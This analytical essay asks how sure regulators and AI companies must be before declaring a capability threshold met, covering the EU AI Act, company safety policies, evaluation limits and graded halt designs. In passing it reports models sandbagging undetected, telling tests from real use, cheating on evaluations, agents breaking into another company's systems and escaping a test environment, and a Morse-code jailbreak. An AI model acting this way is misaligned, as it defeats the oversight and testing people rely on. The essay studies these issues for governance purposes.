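No international body decides whether an AI model has met a capability threshold. As of December 2026, the European Commission can classify a model as posing a systemic risk, and the leading AI companies decide whether their own models have reached the thresholds in their safety policies. EU law sets a standard of proof for issuing an alert about a model, but not for classifying it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how sure they must be before declaring a threshold met.

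### The European Union's compute presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument.

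This presumption avoids most of the difficulty of setting a standard of proof, because a developer can work out the number of operations from its chips and their running time, while people can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. UN commissions of inquiry have no comparable rule, such as a presumption that an army shelled a hospital if it fired more than a thousand shells in a day.

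Compute thresholds are weak because computing power is only an indirect measure of ability. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that training most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover them. But California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so some of the most capable models in the world may fall outside it.

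### "Reason to suspect"

The Commission can also designate a model that the compute presumption missed. *Recital 113*, part of the lawmakers' explanation and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides for this if the Commission "becomes aware of the fact" that the model meets the requirements. That wording treats the answer as already known and does not specify how sure the Commission must be.

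The European Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the Commission an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require at least a simple majority for an alert because of how it could affect the developer.

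"Reason to suspect" is close to reasonable suspicion. That standard suits an alert, which, like the Darfur commission's sealed list, is only a request for someone else to investigate. The Commission can then demand documents and information from the developer under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also have the model withdrawn from the market.

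The Act therefore requires more certainty as the consequences grow, as the ICC's rules do. But it leaves a gap at the middle stage, when the Commission decides whether a model belongs in the class. The powers to investigate have applied only since 2 August 2026, so any practice that might fill this gap is at most four months old.

### The "cannot rule out" test

Anthropic published the first company framework for dangerous capabilities in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds.

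In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. It had not concluded that the model could do so. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the weaker safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In July OpenAI took the same approach to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It applied the safeguards meant for models that can help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

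This reverses the test a commission of inquiry applies. A commission makes a finding only if the evidence is strong enough to support it. The two companies started with the stricter safeguards and asked whether the evidence was strong enough to do without them. When the evidence is poor, a company using this test therefore has to apply the stricter safeguards, whereas a commission has to refrain from making a finding.

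If a company must be 95 per cent sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability before ruling the ability out, it will apply the safeguards to any model that is more than 5 per cent likely to have it.

| Probability that the model has the ability | Balance of probabilities | "Cannot rule out", at 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | No finding | Weaker safeguards |
| 20 per cent | No finding | Stricter safeguards |
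| 60 per cent | Threshold met | Stricter safeguards |

Acting at 5 per cent makes sense under the error-cost formula if leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 19 times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one. That ratio is easy to believe if the safeguard is a filter that blocks some questions about viruses, but harder if it is a halt that costs billions of dollars. The 95 per cent figure is only an illustration, and a company that meant 80 per cent by "rule out" would let through many models that a company that meant 95 per cent would not.

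"We cannot rule it out" is also a much weaker claim than "the threshold is met". It describes the company's evidence as much as the model, so a company that ran no tests could truthfully say it of every model it has, including harmless ones.

Ruling an ability out has become harder since 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it no longer had to settle the threshold question before publishing one.

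Success on a capability test is more informative than failure. A model that builds a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may not have been tested in a way that brings it out, or may have failed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. That is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it is a reason to put less trust in results that suggest a model lacks a dangerous capability.

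### OpenAI's finding on Astra

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at "Critical", the higher of the two levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). At the lower level, "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It starts from automated tests with scores set in advance and can ask experts to investigate further. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI's framework does not specify how sure the group must be. OpenAI wants its tests to produce few false findings (high precision) and miss few true ones (high recall), but it does not specify which error the group should prefer when the tests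 are ambiguous.

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI reached its finding on Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that Astra "may" meet the threshold and that OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold. The run was on hold partly because OpenAI's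 agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) declared that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

The evidence was strong, because a model is very unlikely to achieve Astra's results by luck. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

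This evidence less clearly covers every element of the first definition. Browsers and operating systems are important targets, but the definition requires success against *many* critical systems. It also excludes human intervention, and OpenAI did not explain how much the experts helped. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have inferred that a model able to break into these systems could break into others. That inference would be reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI considered the finding probable or nearly certain.

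By the time OpenAI made the finding, the halt rule also had little left to stop. The new safeguards were in place and the large training run had been going for four days, although some smaller experiments were still on hold. The weaker statement of 7 August affected OpenAI's work much more than the finding did. Acting early on weak evidence was sensible. But a company that controls the timing can wait until its safeguards are ready before it declares a threshold met, so that the declaration never disrupts its work.

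### Anthropic's several standards

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. AiNews reported that Anthropic had expected predefined thresholds to give the industry clear points at which to act together, but found itself in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed them.

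A finding that Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research has been met can involve several standards of proof. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that likely relate to automation. If AI systems would normally become nine times more effective in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would make them 81 times more effective in that year. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, but it need only be "plausible" that automation was a substantial cause.

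"Plausible" is a very low standard, perhaps lower than reasonable suspicion. It makes sense here because causes are hard to prove. Progress could also have sped up because Anthropic hired more people or bought more chips, and separating these effects might take longer than the next doubling. By contrast, the 2025 commission on Gaza applied its strictest test to genocidal intent, the element that was hardest to prove.

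Anthropic thinks the developer of a model that has passed a threshold should have to make a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic does not define "strong". It asks for "very high evidentiary standards" when AI systems have done much of the risk analysis and might have manipulated the evidence. It would also like outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough, and countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence". These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to follow them alone.

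Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, which makes the finding that it has reached one less important. If testers miss the crossing, some safeguards are already in place. The drawback is that a larger number of harmless models have unnecessary safeguards.

### Proposals for shared limits

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules" and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. One approach is to limit computing power by treaty. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would have to establish how much computing a developer had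 used, which is easier than establishing what the resulting model can do. But the limit would need to fall as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also did not propose a standard of proof.

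They did suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. Developers usually report its logarithm, called *loss*. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

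Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train a model, even if the computing power stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who thought perplexity much better than computing power alone for this reason. McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models supports this view.

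Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He agreed that pretraining loss is useful for research and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss does not reflect that stage.

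Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a perplexity limit would miss. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a fixed limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and models that never crossed it would gain in about two years what the frontier now gains in one. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, since companies facing a limit would put more effort into the methods it did not cover.

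A company could measure its model's perplexity very precisely, so it would seldom doubt whether it had reached the limit. In Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a particular milestone. Deciding whether monitoring is good enough would be harder than measuring perplexity. It takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether a model is dangerous, and a standard of proof would matter most for this decision.

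Each company would also apply the limits to itself, using figures that outsiders normally cannot see. Kaplan's charts included three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. According to 机器之心, the November model was clearly better than the best public Claude model. If a limit had existed that autumn, only Anthropic would have known whether its model had crossed it.

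## Which of the reasons carry over to AI capability findings

UN commissions of inquiry defend their low standard of proof by saying that they cannot compel evidence, that governments keep them out, and that they are not courts. A trigger body might be able to give some of the same reasons, depending on the law that creates it. The researchers cited below were writing about AI testing, not UN commissions, so applying the commissions' reasons to their work is an inference.

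### The power to compel evidence

Commissions lack a court's powers because the states that create them choose not to grant those powers. A treaty or statute could give them to a trigger body from the start. EU law, for example, lets the European Commission demand documents and source code. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), inspectors would verify that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds a verification authority whose inspectors would check that nobody in the member countries was researching prohibited topics.

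The lack of powers remains a problem when dealing with countries outside the treaty and with secret projects. Inspectors cannot enter a data centre if its host country never agreed to admit them, or if they do not know the data centre exists. A member can also stop cooperating, so a trigger body could lose its powers over a country just when it most needed them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Russia suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, while accusing the Americans of breaking it.

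Even then, weak powers are a poor reason for a low standard of proof, as they were for the Darfur commission. A trigger body that knows little about a foreign laboratory can admit this and ask for an inspection instead of declaring that the laboratory has crossed a threshold.

Today's outside testers are in much the same position as a UN commission. METR tests models by agreement with their developers. When METR (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR believed OpenAI was only checking for confidential material, but it warned readers not to treat the review as formal oversight.

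Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers catch up. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions. Both restrictions came from private agreements, so a law could remove them.

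### Access to the model

A commission needs to enter a territory. A trigger body needs the model, the tools that people will use with it, and the records of its training. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to the model itself:

- With *black-box* access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
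- With *grey-box* access, they can also see some of its internal workings and train it further on their own data.
- With *white-box* access, they can see and change everything inside it.

The level of access matters because a model can look less capable than it is. If its developer has trained it to refuse questions about viruses, a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what it can do. The tester would learn more from a version without that training, and further training on relevant data might bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to also reduce wrongful findings, because testers can repeat their tests and understand the results better.

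Testers also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and did not try to verify whether the model met any specific threshold. Developers usually keep these periods short to protect their release dates. If short testing periods justified findings on weaker evidence, a developer could lower the standard of proof by choosing an earlier release date.

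A trigger body could respond to obstruction much more easily than a commission can. Syria's government kept running the country after it refused to admit the commission. But a law could keep a model off the market until its developer let the testers in, so refusing would cost the developer money every day. Commissions can defend a low standard by arguing that governments should not benefit from keeping them out, but that argument would not apply to a developer that gains nothing by keeping testers out.

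Training records are also easier to check than an army's logbooks, because inspectors could rerun some of the recorded computations but could not rerun a battle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests this as a partial way to verify an agreement between countries to keep certain dangerous information out of training data.

### Testing a capability again

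A massacre happens once, and witnesses may forget it, flee or die, so investigators may be unable to strengthen weak evidence. Weak evidence about an AI capability is often temporary, because a second team can test the same model later if it is kept unchanged. A trigger body in doubt should therefore usually run another test before it considers lowering its standard.

Some capability thresholds are harder to retest because they concern a company's recent past. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research can depend on whether progress has doubled in speed and whether automation contributed. METR found that much of the redacted evidence on these questions had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. Under the lenient reading of "reasonable grounds", two bodies could use evidence like this to reach opposite findings on whether the threshold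 was met.

Repeating a test also doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR tried to estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

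| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The judgement was reasonable, but it depended partly on results supplied by OpenAI, whose model METR was reviewing.

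Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which can lead to wrongful findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. Asking the models about it was of limited use, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI explains in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it worries that pressure to work quickly could make this difficult.

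Other problems cause testers to miss capabilities that a model has. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites research in which mistakes in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks in many tests. A model that cannot open a file may still be able to solve the problem inside it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a finding by the testing organisation Apollo Research that models which fail a plain test often succeed when given better tools and instructions. Sometimes testers do not think of the right question. One model consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which mentions the case, concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

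Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, ten clean results may be little better evidence than one. Access helps with this problem too. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), reviewing GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that it was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. A trigger body with legal powers could require developers to provide access to a model's reasoning and answer such a checklist, and could punish false answers.

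Even honest, careful measurements can contain a systematic error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind METR's estimates. It found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A true horizon of 10 hours could be measured as anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours, however many times the model took the test. If a treaty set a threshold at 15 hours, that error could determine whether the model was found to have crossed it.

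Models are getting harder to test as they improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University that models master tests within months that were meant to challenge them for years. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a model just above a threshold from one far beyond it. Access therefore carries over as a practical problem, but a trigger body can do much more about it than a commission can. The remaining problem is mostly one of measurement.

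### When nobody reviews the finding

Commissions say they can accept more doubt than a court because a court may examine the matter later. The Darfur commission left the suspects on its list to a prosecutor, and even the chemical weapons team's findings led to a penalty only after member states had voted. A trigger body cannot give this reason if its finding automatically halts a training run and nobody reviews the finding, because the finding then also decides the penalty.

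A right of appeal would help only if judges decided appeals quickly and examined the evidence afresh to determine whether it was strong enough to justify a halt. A developer that won its appeal after a year would still have lost that year. If the judges considered only whether the trigger body had reasonable grounds, they might uphold a finding that they thought was probably false.

The best remaining defence of a low standard is that missing a dangerous capability could do much more harm than wrongly declaring one. A government can lift a mistaken halt, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. This defence would apply just as well if the trigger body had a court's full powers.

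Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to releasing a model. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release it only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. This is the error-cost formula written as odds. Kaur adds that how strong the evidence from a clean test must be also depends on the probability, before testing, that the model was unsafe.

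### What a test result proves

Suppose a trigger body tests 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous capability, so the *prior* (the chance before testing that a model has it) is 10 per cent. The test detects the capability in 80 per cent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of those that do not. These invented figures are enough to calculate how likely a model is to have the capability, given its test result.

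The test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has an 80 in 125 chance of being dangerous:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64 per cent.

The other 875 models get a clean result, but 20 of them are dangerous, or about 2 per cent.

Now suppose the test detects only half of the dangerous models, perhaps because the testers had a week instead of a month or because some models underperformed. It misses 50 of them, so the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises to about 5.5 per cent. A positive result also becomes less informative, because only 53 per cent of flagged models are dangerous.

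The table compares these figures with the thresholds that different error costs imply.

| Relative cost of the errors | Halt if the probability is above | Flagged by the good test (64 per cent) | Clean on the good test (2 per cent) | Clean on the weak test (5.5 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed finding is 19 times as bad | 5 per cent | Halt | No halt | Halt |
| A missed finding is 4 times as bad | 20 per cent | Halt | No halt | No halt |
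| Both are equally bad | 50 per cent | Halt | No halt | No halt |
| A wrongful finding is twice as bad | 67 per cent | No halt | No halt | No halt |

The first row shows a problem with very low standards. With the weak test, the body would have to halt all 1,000 models, 900 of them harmless. It would halt even the models that tested clean, so the test results would not affect its decision. The "cannot rule out" rule has the same weakness when tests are poor.

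A second positive result would raise the probability from 64 to about 97 per cent, enough for any standard in the table, but only if the two tests are independent. Kaur explains that, to be independent, the second test must start again with a different operator or a fresh random seed and carry nothing over from the first. If an expert asks a model a hundred questions and bases each one on the previous answer, that counts as one trial, not a hundred. Two tests with the same software bug are not independent either, because the model can use the bug to cheat both times. OHCHR's corroboration rule guards against a similar problem.

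The trigger body also has to know how often its test detects the capability. Kaur recommends measuring this rate on a model that certainly has the capability. She writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a published rate may be too high if the model under examination behaves differently when it recognises a test. The trigger body could then believe that a clean result leaves a 2 per cent risk that the model has the capability, when the true figure is 5.5 per cent.

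Clean results prove even less about rare behaviour. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of giving none in a test of 520 prompts. According to Kaur, testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance below 5 per cent. But a single success that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model has the capability. A high standard of proof is therefore more practical for declaring a threshold met than for declaring a model safe.

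### The case against a low standard

In the example with the good test, a body that halted every flagged model would halt 125, of which 45 are harmless, so more than a third of its findings would be wrong. Developers would learn to expect mistakes, and governments might stop enforcing the halts, including those on the 80 dangerous models. The error-cost formula leaves out this loss of trust.

Rivals could also exploit a low standard. A company gains when a competitor's training stops, and a country may too. If they would accuse a rival whether or not its model was dangerous, their accusations are almost no evidence of danger. Suppose so many companies make such accusations that only 2 per cent of the accused models are dangerous. Three out of four halts based on the good test would then be mistaken. A trigger body could protect itself by using a realistic prior and by letting an accusation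 start a test without counting it as evidence.

A wrongful halt also delays whatever good the model would have done. OpenAI's leaders mention new treatments for diseases and better defences against cyberattacks among AI's benefits. If a cancer drug arrives a year late, patients die whom it would have saved, even though nobody can name them. Counting only the developer's lost income would therefore make a low standard look better than it is.

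A trigger body that halts a careful company on weak evidence could make AI more dangerous, because a careless rival outside the treaty may continue and reach the same capability first, with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's leaders argue for shared rules because cautious companies could otherwise fall behind. According to Constantin, they wrote that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September.

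These objections are strongest against long halts. A mistaken two-year halt could ruin a developer, whereas one of four weeks would probably delay a product. The objections also apply less to cheap safeguards, which a trigger body could require on fairly weak evidence.

### Three designs

A trigger body could use a single low standard, a single high standard, or grades of proof like those of El Salvador's commission, with a different consequence for each grade. With grades, the body might order a short provisional halt on reasonable grounds and require stronger evidence to extend it.

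Suppose each design starts with the good test of the same 1,000 models. A second, independent test, with full access to the model, detects 95 per cent of the dangerous models it examines and again gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The designs use it differently:

- *One low standard.* The body halts all 125 flagged models for a year and does not run the second test.
- *One high standard.* The body runs the second test on the flagged models while they stay in use, and halts only those flagged twice.
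- *Graded findings.* The body halts all 125 models during the second test, then extends the halt only for those flagged twice.

| Design | Dangerous models in use during the second test | Dangerous models in use afterwards | Harmless models halted for the long term | Harmless models halted briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low standard | 20 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| One high standard | 100 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
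| Graded findings | 20 | 24 | 2 | 43 |

For the low standard, which has no second test, the first column covers the same period as in the other designs.

Suppose a dangerous model in use for a year does 40 units of harm, halting a harmless one for a year does 10, and the second test takes a tenth of the year. The low standard then leads to 1,250 units of harm, the high standard to about 1,280 and the graded system to about 1,010. The graded system leads to the least harm as long as a missed capability is between roughly half as bad and eleven times as bad as a wrongful halt. Outside that range, one of the single standards does better. If a missed capability were 20 times as bad, for example, the trigger body should keep all 125 models halted.

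The graded system works only if testers use the short halt to get better evidence. If the second test were no better than the first, 27 per cent of the models released after it would be dangerous. If a missed capability is four times as bad as a wrongful halt, a halt is justified when the chance of danger is above 20 per cent, so the trigger body would have been wrong to release those models. It should therefore get much deeper access during the halt than it had before. The EU code's 20 business days would be a sensible starting length for the halt, although nobody has shown that this is long enough for the hardest tests.

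The case for requiring a higher standard to extend a halt is less obvious. A longer halt does more damage if the model is harmless, but it also prevents more damage if the model is dangerous. If both harms grow at the same rate, the threshold stays the same, as it did when the gravity of a crime tripled the harm from both kinds of error. A better argument is that a stricter standard has little downside once the evidence is good. After the second test in the example, models flagged twice are 97 per cent likely to be dangerous, compared with about 9 per cent for those flagged once. Any standard between those figures gives the same decisions, and a stricter one offers more protection if the assumptions behind the test are slightly wrong. The damage from a wrongful halt may also grow faster than the halt's length, since a company can survive a month without its best model more easily than a year.

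"Clear and convincing evidence" would be a reasonable standard for the extension. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would probably be too strict, because a developer can nearly always suggest another explanation for a test result, such as a leaked answer or help from an expert.

A few rules would prevent the provisional halt from becoming permanent by default. The halt should end on a fixed date unless the trigger body makes the second finding, and the body should not be able to renew it on the same evidence. People who did not make the first finding should decide whether to extend the halt, since they have less reason to defend that finding. The body should also word the two findings differently, unlike the chemical weapons team's report, which used one phrase for findings of unequal strength.

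A developer should not benefit from refusing access, so the fixed date should be postponed for as long as the testers are kept out. If the developer has an innocent reason for refusing, such as protecting trade secrets, the testers could examine the model on its premises and keep the details confidential. They would still have to publish enough of their reasoning for others to judge how strong the finding is.

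All three designs miss the 20 dangerous models that the first test did not flag. Changing the standard of proof for flagged models cannot catch them, so the trigger body would need a better first test or basic safeguards on every model. The graded system would also do little against a secret project or a laboratory outside the treaty, where nobody can order a halt or run the second test. In those cases, the trigger body would have to rely on satellite images, chip sales and people who had left the project, much as the Syria commission relied on refugees. Reasonable grounds would be enough for it to ask for an inspection, but it should describe its conclusion as a suspicion.
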